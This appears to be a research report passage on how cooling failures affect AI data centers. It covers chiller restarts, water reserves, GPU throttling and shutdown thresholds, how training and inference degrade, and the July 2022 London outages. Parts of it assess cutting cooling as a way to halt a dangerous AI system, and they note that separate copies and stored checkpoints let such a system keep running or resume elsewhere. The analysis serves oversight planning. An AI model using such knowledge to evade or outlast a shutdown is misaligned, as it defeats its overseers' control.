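Hot water can also stop a chiller that has restarted. In the chiller's evaporator, water from the building heats a refrigerant, which boils. A compressor raises the vapor's pressure, and the vapor then releases its heat as it condenses in a second vessel, the condenser. Hotter water makes the refrigerant boil at a higher temperature and pressure. R-134a, a common refrigerant, boils at about 3.5 bar at 5°C and 7.7 bar at 30°C. The vapor is also denser, so the compressor takes in more of it with each turn, which increases the load on its motor and the heat the condenser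 must release. If the pressure or the motor current gets too high, safety controls shut the chiller down.

Wild says this happened in Sydney, where restarted chillers shut down again within minutes because of overpressure in the evaporators. The water keeps warming while the chillers are off, which makes them harder to restart. If the computers kept running at full load with no heat rejection, the 50-cubic-meter loop would be about 29 K warmer than normal after 10 minutes. Before the chillers could run again, an operator might have to shut down some of the computers or use a tank to cool the water.

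### How much storage a site can have

Operators can also gain time by keeping the water colder than the computers need. RagingWire, a data center company, did this until it adopted a faster chiller restart system. According to ITPro Today's *Speeding Up Those Chiller Restarts*, the company could then raise its chilled-water temperature by 5°F (2.8 K). In the 10 MW example, keeping the water 2.8 K colder adds just under a minute.

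For liquid-cooled halls, Sty's *Designing for AI Workloads* describes adding a small storage tank or enlarging the main cooling loops to slow the temperature rise while the plant responds. McGlocklin's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, written for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, recommends tanks on both the chip-side and facility loops. A tank on the chip-side loop would still help if the facility pumps stopped, provided the CDU pumps kept running.

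Much bigger tanks are possible. *Multi-stage Power Scheduling Framework for Data Center with Chilled Water Storage* (2020) simulates a data center with a cooling load of about 2 MW and a tank that can meet that load for four hours. The tank stores 28,550 megajoules (MJ), which takes about 980 cubic meters of water if the water warms by 7 K. A 10 MW hall would need about 4,900 cubic meters for the same four hours, or roughly two Olympic swimming pools. If the tank was full, the cluster could run for about four hours after the chillers were switched off. But the simulated tank was there to save money in electricity markets, and a real one used that way might be partly depleted when the chillers failed.

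### Losing the water supply

Only sites that evaporate water need a continuous supply. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes a common arrangement in which the chiller passes heat to a separate circuit, the condenser water loop, which carries it to a cooling tower.

Removing 1 MW of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 cubic meters of water an hour, or 36 a day. Trane's *Rethinking Water Usage in Data Centers* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that yields nearly the same amount, then adds the few droplets that wind carries away (drift) and the water that operators regularly drain to remove minerals left by evaporation (blowdown). These losses bring the total to about 2.2 cubic meters an hour per MW. The 10 MW hall would need 22 cubic meters an hour, or about 520 a day.

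Actual water use depends on the weather. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities and found that evaporative systems used between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour. One liter per kilowatt-hour equals one cubic meter an hour per MW. Use was lowest in cold places, where the outdoor air removes much of the heat without evaporation, and highest in hot, dry ones.

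A small water reserve can keep cooling towers running for a long time because a cubic meter of water absorbs nearly 60 times as much heat by evaporating as by warming 10 K. The 200 cubic meters that would cool the hall for 14 minutes as thermal storage would supply its cooling towers for about nine hours.

Designers commonly plan for a 12-hour water reserve, the figure usually associated with the Uptime Institute's Tier Standard, a voluntary rating system for data centers. For 10 MW, that is about 260 cubic meters. The operator could make the same water last nearly 18 hours by pausing blowdown, but minerals would build up in the tower. Deliveries could extend the supply further, though at this scale a 20-cubic-meter tanker would have to arrive slightly more than once an hour.

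Very large sites can't count on tankers to replace a lost water supply. Trane estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center may use more than 9,500 gallons of water a minute, or about 2,160 cubic meters an hour. Delivering that much by road would take more than a hundred tankers an hour. A twelve-hour supply would be about 26,000 cubic meters.

Once the reserve is gone, the condenser loop heats up. The chillers shut down because they can't get rid of their heat, and the facility water starts to warm at the rate worked out above. An operator would have hours of warning before those last few minutes, enough to move work elsewhere or shut the computers down in an orderly way. The same delay would make cutting the water supply a very poor way to stop an AI system quickly.

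The mains water supply hardly matters at a site with dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. The cooling water circulates in a closed loop, so the site needs more only to replace small leaks or refill the loop after maintenance. According to Trane, both types of equipment reject heat without using water, but they use more electricity in hot weather.

Adiabatic assist is an intermediate design that wets a pad in front of a dry cooler or air-cooled chiller so that evaporation cools the incoming air. Operators use it only when it's hot outside, and Trane says it needs 70–80% less water than open cooling towers. A site built this way could lose its water supply in winter without any effect, but would lose cooling capacity if the supply failed during a heatwave.

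### How heatwaves reduce capacity

A dry cooler removes heat in proportion to how much hotter its water is than the outdoor air. Heydari, Gharaibeh and colleagues, in *Parameters of performance*, tested a smaller machine of the same kind, a CDU that cools its liquid with room air instead of facility water. With the fans at full speed, it removed 89.9 kW while supplying coolant 18.3 K hotter than the incoming air. In another run with a similar coolant flow, it removed 56 kW with a temperature difference of 11.7 K. The CDU removed a little under 5 kW per degree of difference in both runs.

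At that rate, the unit could supply 45°C coolant to a load of about 88 kW when the air was 27°C, but only about 49 kW at 35°C. Outdoor dry coolers have much larger coils, but their capacity is also proportional to the gap between coolant and air temperature. Suppose a site's coolers can just supply 45°C water at full load when it is 35°C outside. On a 40°C day, they could remove only half as much heat at that water temperature. If the operator kept the computers at full load, the water would settle at about 50°C. The example chip would then run at 70°C, still 17 degrees below its throttling point.

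In a heatwave, the water settles at a higher temperature, and the computers may therefore keep running for as long as the hot weather lasts.

Chillers behave differently because they can shut down abruptly. On a hot day, a chiller has to move heat from the same cold water to a higher outdoor temperature. Engineers call this temperature difference lift, and Trane explains that more lift takes more power. More lift also raises the pressure in the condenser, and safety controls stop the chiller if the pressure gets too high. The remaining chillers then take on its share of the heat, which can overload them too. Extreme heat caused chiller failures in London in July 2022.

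Cooling towers handle dry heat better because their performance depends on the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in the outdoor air. This is well below the ordinary air temperature in dry weather but close to it in humid weather, so the advantage shrinks as humidity rises.

### What warm-water cooling changes

The simplest way to avoid chiller failures is to cool with water warm enough that no chillers are needed. ACHR News' *ASHRAE Offers Free Whitepaper on Liquid Cooled Data Processing Environments* (2011) reported that ASHRAE already had a class for facility water at up to 45°C. NVIDIA has now designed its densest racks to accept coolant that warm.

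Zhang and colleagues calculated how warm the water entering the racks must be for a site to run without chillers at least 99.5% of the time. With 33°C water, evaporative systems could do this in all 19 climate zones studied, while dry coolers needed 49°C water. With 45°C water, dry coolers were enough on 77.2% of the world's land area.

These results leave up to 44 hours a year when a site might still need chillers, and those are likely to be the hottest hours. Zhang and colleagues also used weather data for a typical year, which leaves out unusual heatwaves. Even in a typical year, Abu Dhabi needed 34°C water with evaporation and 50°C without it. A site in a hot climate would need either spare dry coolers or some chillers for the hottest days.

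A plant without chillers can recover from a power cut much faster because its pumps and fans can restart as soon as they have power, with no compressor or refrigerant pressure to bring under control. The fans still take time to settle. In a detailed simulation of a dry-cooler plant in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, the water took just under 7 minutes to return to within 0.1 K of 45°C after an abrupt change in computing load. But the fans were removing heat throughout that time, and the water was slightly too cold when the disturbance began.

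Warm water leaves a smaller temperature margin. With coolant at 30°C, the example chip would run at 50°C and have 37 degrees to spare, compared with 22 degrees when the coolant is at 45°C. In the 10 MW hall, that 15-degree difference shortens the time available by a little over 5 minutes. In exchange, a warm-water site doesn't have to wait 4 to 15 minutes for chillers to restart, which is a good trade if the fans and pumps restart quickly. The trade is worse at a site that still relies on chillers during hot weather, because that site has both the smaller margin and the slow restart.

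The comparison assumes that the same chip could use either coolant temperature, but some future chips may need the colder coolant just to run normally. Vertiv's *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature* summarizes a white paper in which AMD, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA, Samsung and Vertiv agreed on 30°C as a long-term minimum for data center coolant. They wanted to give operators a fixed target because lowering a building's coolant temperature after construction can require more chillers. One reason chips may need colder coolant is that the memory stacked beside the processor can have a lower temperature limit. Early versions were limited to 85°C in normal operation, compared with 105°C for the processor. On such hardware, 30°C coolant might leave no more margin than 45°C coolant leaves on a chip designed for it.

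Warmer coolant also makes chips draw more power. Zhang and colleagues found that, for current GPUs with evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. Some operators may therefore run their water well below 45°C even where the hardware can run at that temperature, which leaves them extra thermal margin if cooling fails.

### Failure types and times

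The times below are for a 10 MW hall at full load unless the table gives another size. For chiller failures, the low end of each range is the time until warm water first arrives or a 10 K rise occurs, and the high end is the time until the example chip would throttle.

| What fails | Time before it affects computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant flow to the chips | Seconds to half a minute | Binghamton test and industry estimates |
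| Chillers and facility pumps, with no batteries or storage for cooling | Seconds to a minute or two | Wild; heat balance |
| Chillers only, with 50 cubic meters of water in the loop | About 2 to 9 minutes | Heat balance |
| Chillers only, with an added 200-cubic-meter tank | About 17 to 38 minutes | Heat balance |
| Chillers only, with a full four-hour tank (2 MW site) | About 4 hours | *Multi-stage Power Scheduling Framework for Data Center with Chilled Water Storage* |
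| A fifth of the heat rejection | About 17 to 38 minutes, or no interruption if the load falls by a fifth | Heat balance |
| Dry-cooler capacity in a heatwave | Often no interruption, but hotter chips or a reduced load | Heat balance |
| Mains water at a site with cooling towers and a 12-hour reserve | About 12 to 18 hours | Trane's rates of water loss |
| Mains water at a site with dry coolers | Almost no effect | Trane |

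## Does an overheating cluster stop or only slow down?

An overheating cluster usually slows down if it still has some cooling, and probably stops if coolant no longer reaches the chips. The effect also depends on the workload, since a large training job can halt when a single server drops out, while a cluster that answers users' requests loses capacity gradually.

### From full speed to shutdown

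NVIDIA's data-center GPUs respond to heat in three steps. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring tool, defines a maximum operating temperature, above which software lowers the clock speed. At a slightly higher temperature, the hardware cuts the clock speed "by a factor of 2 or more", according to NVIDIA. At the shutdown temperature, the GPU switches itself off.

NVIDIA (2022) published the thresholds for the H100 PCIe, a 350 W version of the H100 that plugs into a standard server slot. NVIDIA gives them as the number of degrees left before the first slowdown.

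| Degrees left | What the GPU does |
|---|---|
| More than 0°C | Runs normally |
| 0°C | Software starts to lower the clock speed |
| −2°C | Hardware halves the clock speed |
| −5°C | The GPU shuts down |

One 400 W GPU shuts down only 7 degrees above the temperature at which it first slows down. Its software slowdown starts at 85°C, its hardware slowdown at 89°C and its shutdown at 92°C, according to a user's readout in *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the equivalent figures for the GPUs in the GB200 and GB300, but an operator can read a GPU's thresholds with nvidia-smi if the GPU supports it.

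If some cooling remains, the software slowdown may hold the temperature near the limit, so the GPU never gets hot enough to trigger the hardware slowdown or shutdown.

The memory stacked beside the processor has its own temperature limit, 95°C in the forum readout. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024), the software slowdown keeps both the processor and the memory within their limits, so hot memory can slow a GPU whose processor is cool enough. But only the processor's temperature can trigger a shutdown, so hot memory alone apparently would not switch the GPU off.

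Management software can also take a server out of service before its GPUs shut down. NVIDIA's *Runbook* describes an optional check in the company's fault-management software that treats a GPU exceeding its hardware slowdown threshold as a fatal fault. The software then stops sending new work to the server, and staff move any remaining work elsewhere. Ordinary throttling doesn't count as fatal, and the warning clears by itself once the GPU cools.

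### Why one hot GPU slows a whole training job

In a large training job, thousands of GPUs each work on part of a step and then combine their results, so none can continue until the slowest has finished. If one GPU takes 12 seconds and the rest take 10, the step takes at least 12 seconds.

*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon finds slow machines in its training clusters. Of the four GPUs it lists, the two at 50°C and 60°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz (GHz), the one at 69°C at 1.78 GHz, and the one at 77°C at 1.38 GHz, 28% slower than the coolest. The two hotter GPUs slowed at temperatures well below those in the forum readout. They may have had lower temperature limits, or their memory may have been too hot.

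Go, Wu and colleagues measured the same problem on clusters of up to 64 GPUs in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025). Air flows from front to back through their H200 servers, and the GPUs at the back ran up to 27% hotter than those at the front. The rear GPUs throttled and delayed the others. During the study, a power fault in one server also made its GPUs more than four times slower, which disrupted the entire job. A server slowed as much by heat should have a similar effect.

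Small temperature differences between GPUs slow a cluster much less than overheating does. *Lit Silicon* (Kurzynski and Aga, 2025) found that hotter AMD GPUs slowed cooler ones in the same server. Adjusting the GPUs' power to compensate improved performance by up to 6%. Go and colleagues gave the hotter GPUs less work, which improved efficiency by 4% for one model but reduced it by 7% for another because the uneven split caused new delays.

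A cooling failure in a few racks can therefore slow a job that spans a whole building. The other racks stay cool, but their GPUs spend more time waiting.

### What happens when a server drops out

A training job keeps the model and the details of its progress in GPU memory, often split across servers. If one server shuts down, the job loses the part stored there and can't continue. The software therefore regularly saves a copy of the job's state, called a checkpoint, to storage. After a failure, it loads the latest checkpoint onto working machines and repeats the work done since. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure would waste 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart.

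Amazon's system restarts jobs on purpose when a server becomes too slow. According to Liu and colleagues, the system waits until the next checkpoint to respond to a lasting slowdown of about 10%. At 20% or more, it immediately restarts the job with a replacement server. The slow server must pass one to two hours of performance tests before rejoining the cluster.

Restarts like these are routine at this scale. Amazon averaged 6.6 hours between failures when it relied on standard hardware tests and 16.7 hours with the full monitoring system. Losing one server to heat would normally cause a brief interruption, provided a cool replacement was available.

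If a cooling failure affects the whole cluster, no servers are left to take over, and the job stays halted until cooling returns. Automatic monitoring may not help much either. Amazon's software collects hardware readings every 30 to 60 seconds and compares each server with others in the same job. If coolant stopped flowing, the GPUs could throttle before the next reading, and servers that warmed together would not stand out from one another.

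The warning time also affects how much work survives. After a chiller failure, a job might have several minutes to save a final checkpoint, but a pump failure may leave only seconds. In both cases, earlier checkpoints remain in storage, so anyone with access to them and enough hardware could resume training elsewhere.

### Why inference fades instead of halting

For inference, which is the use of a trained model to answer requests, operators usually run many copies of the model on separate servers and send each request to one copy. If 10 of 100 copies shut down, the other 90 can keep working. Users notice only if the remaining copies can't keep up with demand.

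Heat may also reach the copies at different times, which *ETCInfer* attributes to uneven airflow and the servers' positions in the racks. Some copies would start missing their response-time targets while others still ran at full speed.

Each copy of a very large model may need several servers or a whole rack. Losing one server can stop that copy, as it can a small training job, but copies in other racks keep running.

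Go and colleagues found that inference used less power on average than training and produced less heat, though it had short bursts of high power. A cluster that ran only inference could therefore lose more of its cooling before it had to slow down.

If a dangerous AI system runs as many separate copies, removing cooling stops it completely only when the cooling loss reaches every server that hosts a copy. Until then, the system keeps running with fewer or slower copies.

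### How much computing partial cooling allows

The main objection to using cooling loss to halt a cluster is that heat falls with load. If the cooling plant loses half its capacity, the operator can halve the cluster's power and keep it running indefinitely. Google reduced its load this way when cooling failed in London in July 2022.

Halving the power costs less than half the speed. Most of a busy processor's power goes into switching its transistors, and this dynamic power depends on voltage (V) and clock speed (f):

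P ∝ V² f

A slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in proportion to clock speed, power is proportional to the cube of clock speed:

P ∝ f³

In an idealized case where power scales with the cube of clock speed, chips at half power run at about 79% of their normal clock speed (the cube root of 0.5). A cluster with half its cooling would therefore do nearly four-fifths of its normal work.

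Real GPUs do worse than this, partly because some of their power doesn't depend on clock speed. Transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, and this static power rises with temperature. Memory also uses power, leaving less for the processor. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of the H100 and H200 under different power limits, reports that the H100's memory drew up to about 100 to 110 W.

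Suppose 30% of a GPU's normal power is fixed and the rest follows the cube law. If total power falls to half, only 20% is left for switching instead of 70%, and the clock speed falls to 66% of normal. If total power falls below 30%, nothing is left for computing. The operator would then do better to turn off some racks and run the others at their most efficient speed, which in this example is about 60% of normal and takes 45% of normal power.

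| Cooling that remains | Computing under the cube law | Computing if 30% of power is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 79% | 66% |
| 25% | 63% | 33%, with 44% of racks off |
| 10% | 46% | 13%, with 78% of racks off |

Even in the less favorable case, a quarter of the cooling supports a third of normal computing. The last two rows suit inference better than training, because a training job may not restart easily on far fewer GPUs.

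### How real GPUs respond to less power

Power caps show roughly how much throttling slows GPUs, because both lower the clock speed. Engineers have tested power caps much more thoroughly than cooling failures.

Heavy arithmetic slows somewhat more than the cube law predicts. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that performance on a benchmark that multiplies large matrices rose by about 10% with each increase in the power cap between 500 and 700 W. If those increases were 100 W each, lowering the cap from 700 to 500 W would reduce performance by about 17%, compared with the 11% the cube law predicts. Below 400 W, each cut reduced performance much more.

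Some inference work loses no speed at first when an overheating GPU slows down. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During this stage, called decoding, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so a slower GPU may only wait less. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found almost no difference in decoding speed between GPUs capped at 400 W and uncapped GPUs.

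Further power cuts can suddenly reduce speed sharply. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and found that a model working on one request produced about 48 tokens a second with power caps of 400, 500 or 600 W, but about 15 at 300 W. Under the cube law, a 25% cut in power would reduce speed by 9%, but the actual loss was 68%. Each token also took 2.5 times as much energy, so the whole system's power fell by only about a fifth.

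The same GPUs performed better with several requests at once. At four requests per second, the 300 W cap reduced throughput but gave the lowest energy use per token of any cap. The effect of a cooling shortage therefore depends on the work as well as the hardware, and an operator may get more done by turning off some servers than by slowing all of them.

One likely reason for such sharp drops is that transistors stop working reliably below a minimum voltage. Once a chip reaches that voltage, further cuts in clock speed reduce power only in direct proportion. If a chip that otherwise followed the cube law reached its minimum voltage at 70% of normal speed, a quarter of its normal power would support 51% of normal speed instead of 63%.

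The software cap also has a minimum, which is 200 W on an H100 PCIe, or 57% of its normal 350 W. To reduce heat further, the operator would have to lower the clock speed directly, give the GPU less work or switch it off.

The air-cooled parts of a rack may also keep giving off much of their heat when the processors slow down. If the air handlers fail, one overheated network module could interrupt a training job.

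### When the flow stops completely

Reducing the load can't save a liquid-cooled GPU for long if its coolant stops flowing, because little heat can escape by any other route.

In the earlier example, it took 300 J to warm the 1,000 W chip, its cold plate and the coolant inside by one degree. If the chip had the same 5-degree gap between first slowdown and shutdown as the H100 PCIe, it would take 1,500 J to go from one to the other.

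| Power after throttling begins | Time from first slowdown to shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1,000 W | 1.5 seconds |
| 500 W | 3 seconds |
| 200 W | 7.5 seconds |
| 48 W | 31 seconds |

The last row uses the power draw from the forum readout, taken when the 400 W GPU was at only 26°C and probably idle. A large GPU may draw more than that when idle.

These times are probably too short, because a busy chip is hotter than its cold plate. When its power drops, that difference shrinks and the chip briefly cools. If it cooled by 8 degrees as its power fell to 200 W, it would take another 12 seconds to warm up again, for a total of about 20 seconds instead of 7.5. The cooler GPU might also speed up again for a moment, which would shorten the extra time.

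A busy GPU that lost all its coolant flow would probably shut down within about a minute. The first shutdown would halt any training job using that GPU. Inference would stop on every rack that shared the failed loop, but not on racks with working pumps.

The Binghamton experiment is the main evidence against this estimate, since none of its processors shut down before the pumps restarted. But those processors drew far less power than a modern GPU, and fans helped cool them. An idle GPU's temperature might still level off if enough heat escaped through the surrounding metal and air, but no one appears to have tested this on current hardware.

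### Lasting damage

Thermal shutdown exists to prevent damage, and a GPU that shuts down properly will probably work again once it cools, but there is little published evidence either way. *ETCInfer* claims that long periods of throttling speed up wear and cause more errors, and Go and colleagues warn that sustained heat can shorten a GPU's life. Neither measured the effect, and both discuss GPUs that run hot for long periods, whereas a cooling failure may last only minutes.

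A common engineering rule of thumb is that parts such as capacitors age twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. By that rule, 10 minutes at 20°C above normal would age them as much as 40 minutes at normal temperature, which hardly matters over several years of use. The rule doesn't apply if a part gets hot enough to fail outright, or if rapid heating and cooling cracks a solder joint, because it covers only gradual aging.

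GPUs can tolerate some memory damage. NVIDIA's GPUs correct single-bit errors, and they detect double-bit errors but can't correct them. Recent models can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one after a reset. Each section of memory has a limited number of spare rows, so a badly damaged GPU could run out of them. NVIDIA doesn't link these repairs specifically to overheating.

Power components may be at greater risk because the GPU's shutdown threshold doesn't directly protect them. The air-cooled power boards in a GB300 rack, for example, could overheat while the GPU's temperature stayed normal. The damage might not be obvious. Liu and colleagues found servers that drew 10–15% less power than the cluster's average and worked noticeably slower, even though their clock speeds looked normal. They suspected faults in the power supply but didn't trace them to heat. Heat can also damage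 hard disks, and some failed after a London hospital's data center overheated in July 2022.

NVIDIA GPUs keep a lifetime count of their memory errors. Operators could compare these counts before and after a cooling failure to see whether the heat did lasting damage, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

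## What happened in London's data centers on 19 July 2022?

On 19 July 2022, London's temperature reached a record of about 40°C, and cooling systems failed or could not keep up at a Google data center, an Oracle data center and two hospital data centers. At Google and at Guy's Hospital, the computers kept running for more than an hour after the cooling problems began, and most stopped only when staff switched them off.

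The heat was expected, according to a review of the failures by Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), the National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs the two hospitals. News reports on 5 July mentioned a possible 40°C, and on 15 July the Met Office, the UK's weather service, issued its first red warning for exceptional heat. London reached 37°C on 18 July, and neither hospital data center had any trouble that day.

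### Google's shutdown

Google Cloud rents computing to other companies, often as virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical servers. It divides its London region into three zones so that a service spread across them can survive the loss of one. The cooling failed in a building that held about 35% of one zone's virtual machines.

Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) includes a preliminary report from 21 July and a final one from 29 July. Google gives times in US Pacific time, eight hours behind London, and the table converts them to London time.

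| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | The cooling begins to falter, according to the preliminary report |
| 14:33 | An alert warns Google of a problem with two cooling systems |
| 15:02 | Engineers begin looking for ways to limit the damage |
| 16:06 | Google ends 42% of the region's preemptible virtual machines |
| 18:05 | Engineers decide to power down the building |
| 20:35 | Engineers correct a mistake in how they had rerouted traffic |
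| 22:13 | Engineers finish repairing the cooling and begin restoring services |
| 04:18, 20 July | Most of the virtual machines start to come back |
| 12:28, 20 July | Google's services are working again, apart from a few cases |
| 05:20, 21 July | Google closes the incident |

The preliminary report lists two separate chiller failures and the hot weather as causes. The final report is less specific and describes a simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems, which should have backed one another up.

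Preemptible virtual machines are a cheaper kind that Google can stop at short notice. Stopping them in the affected zone reduced the heat there, while stopping them in the other two zones only freed space for displaced work. Google was trying to keep the building running on partial cooling, but this didn't prevent a full shutdown. Google doesn't report how much heat it removed, and an idle server still gives off some heat. It later promised to develop better ways to reduce a building's heat in stages.

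Google said the shutdown was meant to prevent a longer outage and damage to the machines. It made the decision about three and a half hours after the alert and more than five and a half hours after the cooling first faltered.

Some equipment may have gone offline earlier. The preliminary report says engineers began powering off servers at 17:04, an hour before the time in the final report. The final report also lists failures between those times. About 38% of the zone's disk volumes became unavailable at 17:13, and some databases went down from 17:25. Engineers may have shut down storage before the other servers, or some storage may have failed in the heat.

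### How one building affected the whole region

A mistake by Google's engineers spread the outage beyond the overheating building. Early in the incident, they tried to route internal traffic away from the affected zone but routed it away from all three zones. Google's storage services keep copies of customers' data in more than one zone, but they could no longer reach any copy of some files.

Between 15:18 and 16:54, before either of the reported shutdown times, only about 86% of attempts to read files stored in the region succeeded, and about 24% of customer projects there had problems. An old rule for placing copies of data, which Google used only in London, had also left some of it more exposed to trouble at a single building.

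Other backup arrangements failed too. Some customers paid for databases that were supposed to switch to another zone automatically, but 31% of the databases whose main copy was in the affected zone had extended downtime because they couldn't switch.

Vertex AI online prediction, Google's service for running trained AI models, had an unusually high error rate from 18:00 until 23:11. These errors are consistent with inference losing capacity gradually, though Google doesn't say how many requests failed or whether the service used GPUs in the building.

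### Why Google's recovery took longer than the repair

Google measures its outage from the decision to power down the building at 18:05. From then, engineers took 4 hours 8 minutes to repair the cooling and 18 hours 23 minutes to restore services, and the last cases took 35 hours 15 minutes. Measured from the 14:33 alert, the cooling repair took 7 hours 40 minutes.

According to the preliminary report, the cooling was fully restored at 23:28, over an hour after the repair time in the final report. The cooling may have worked well enough to restart some servers before it reached full capacity. London stayed above 35°C well into the evening, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*.

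More than three-quarters of the 18-hour, 23-minute incident came after the repair. Engineers had to start the systems behind the virtual machines in a careful order. About 0.6% of the zone's virtual machines then needed manual fixes because Google's management software held conflicting records of them. Engineers finished that work at 10:32 on 21 July, about five hours after the official end of the incident.

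### Two hospital data centers

Guy's and St Thomas' ran 371 IT systems for patient records, prescribing, test results and other work from two data centers less than two miles apart. Each data center was the other's backup, and both used air conditioning with outdoor condensers.

| Time | Guy's Hospital | St Thomas' Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26°C | |
| 12:05 | | A sensor near the condensers shows rising temperatures |
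| 12:18 | First air-conditioning unit trips | |
| 13:15 | | Room reaches 25°C |
| 13:30 | | Staff start trying to hose down the cooling units |
| 13:34 | Staff begin a controlled shutdown | |
| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the condensers, with the room at 45°C | |
| 14:16 | Room reaches 50.3°C | Room reaches 36.2°C |
| 14:22 | | The company managing the computers receives reports of many disk failures |
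| 17:20 | Room is back in its normal range | Room is back in its normal range |
| 18:04 to 22:00 | | More disks and systems fail |
| 09:15, 20 July | Data center is operational again | |

At Guy's, hot outdoor air raised the pressure in the air conditioners' condensers until safety switches shut the units down. The first trip came at 12:18, followed by 17 more in 40 minutes. The room had only four units, so they must have restarted and tripped again several times. That intermittent cooling may explain why the room took about two hours from the first trip to reach 50.3°C.

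Staff began shutting down equipment 76 minutes after the first trip, but the room kept getting hotter for another 42 minutes. Some network equipment overheated and stopped before staff could switch it off.

The cooling at St Thomas' weakened but never stopped. At 14:12, one compressor tripped in one of the four air handling units. Four minutes later, the room reached its peak of 36.2°C, below the equipment's 40°C limit, and reports of disk failures followed within minutes.

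The failed disks belonged to a storage area network, a pool of disks that many servers use. Staff had grouped the disks into arrays of 20 to 22, each of which could lose two disks without losing data. More disks failed while the arrays were rebuilding their contents, and failures continued after the room had cooled.

Guy's and St Thomas' concluded that the disks probably failed through a combination of age, heat and dry air, but couldn't determine how much each contributed. Heat alone doesn't explain the damage, because a different shelf of equipment at St Thomas' reported 43°C and kept working. Humidity had fallen below the recommended 20%, which makes damage from static electricity more likely. NetApp, the manufacturer, cited disks past their recommended life and possibly a missing software fix. It also blamed the number of disks in each array, but the trust didn't consider that important.

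### Why the hospitals were unprepared

The trust found no single root cause. It blamed weak cooling systems, aging equipment, confusing responsibilities and a slow response on the day.

The weaknesses in the cooling were known. A unit at St Thomas' had tripped in hot weather in 2018, and a contractor recommended moving the condensers because they drew in their own hot exhaust. The trust improved the airflow but did not move the condensers. At Guy's, the cooling equipment dated from 2006 and was near the end of its life. In March 2022, a manager asked for £195,000 to replace it, and the request was still awaiting approval in July.

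The cooling units at Guy's were designed for outdoor temperatures of up to 32°C, according to the contractor that serviced them, but they had coped with 38°C in 2019. At St Thomas', the temperature in the data center peaked at 26.5°C on 18 July and 36.2°C the next day, although the outdoor peak rose by only about 3 degrees. Neither site's performance on one hot day reliably predicted how it would handle a slightly hotter one.

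Four days before the failure, a manager told staff to monitor temperatures and warned that they might need to hose down the condensers at St Thomas'. The manager didn't mention Guy's, which had no history of heat problems. On 19 July, a broken hose connector delayed the hosing at St Thomas', and staff at Guy's had trouble finding a water supply. The trust believes that earlier hosing could have prevented the failures. IT Brew's *Google and Oracle's London data centers fry in heat wave* (2022) reports that other operators also hosed their rooftop cooling units, which can shorten the equipment's life.

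Responsibility was split among several organizations. The trust's IT department was in charge of cooling the data centers, while its estates department cooled most of the other buildings. One contractor managed the computers, and another serviced the air conditioning. The contractor managing the computers received an automatic report of 43°C at 13:06 but did not email the trust about the high readings until 27 minutes later.

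### When both backups failed

When Guy's began to overheat, staff planned to move its systems to St Thomas', but the disk failures there made this impossible. The software that copied servers between the sites also got stuck because neither site had a complete, working set, so staff had to extract files by hand. The list showing the order in which to restore systems was itself on a damaged disk.

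An overnight backup from 18 July survived, so 11 storage components could have lost only changes made over less than 24 hours.

The sites were close enough to share the same weather, which made a joint failure more likely but not inevitable, since Google's other two London zones kept running that day. The condition and design of the cooling equipment probably mattered as much as their proximity. After the failure, the engineering firm Arup advised the trust that chillers installed before 2010 are likely to begin failing at 35°C and stop working above 40°C. It expected newer models to work normally up to 40°C and fail above 45°C.

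### Recovery, cost and harm to patients

Guy's data center was operational by the next morning, but the hospitals' IT systems took weeks to recover. The emergency department's system began to return on 24 July and electronic prescribing on 29 July. Most clinical systems were working by the end of August.

The failures affected 750 servers, 145 of which had physical damage. Replacement storage took about four weeks to arrive. Many of the 371 systems also depended on one another in ways that only a few employees understood, so hiring outside technicians wouldn't have helped much.

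The trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology, including data recovery and a temporary cloud service for backups. That figure excludes the wider cost of disrupted care. NetApp also supplied free storage worth an estimated £1 million.

In the two weeks ending 31 July, staff worked largely on paper. The hospitals carried out 68% of the diagnostic tests they would normally do in July, 71% of planned surgical admissions and 84% of outpatient appointments. They sent some heart, vascular and transplant emergencies to other hospitals.

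By the end of September, staff had reported 166 safety incidents linked to the outage.

| Level of harm | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | Staff couldn't safely go ahead with a pancreas transplant |
| Low | 20 | A missed medicine, delayed treatment of a pressure ulcer |
| None | 145 | Appointments not made, errors in copying records |

The transplant patient later had a successful operation. Medical examiners flagged two deaths for investigation, and the trust found that neither was connected to the outage.

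The true harm may have been greater, because staff reported fewer incidents than usual during the outage and the trust was still checking patient records when it published these figures in January 2023. The failures disrupted care for thousands of people, which is a serious objection to deliberately cutting off cooling to a building that also serves hospitals or other essential users.

### Oracle's shutdown

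Oracle's London data center had a similar failure. ITPro's *Google and Oracle data centres hit by issues amidst hottest ever UK day* quotes Oracle as saying that two cooler units failed when the heat pushed them beyond their design limits. As the temperature rose, some servers went into "protective shut down".

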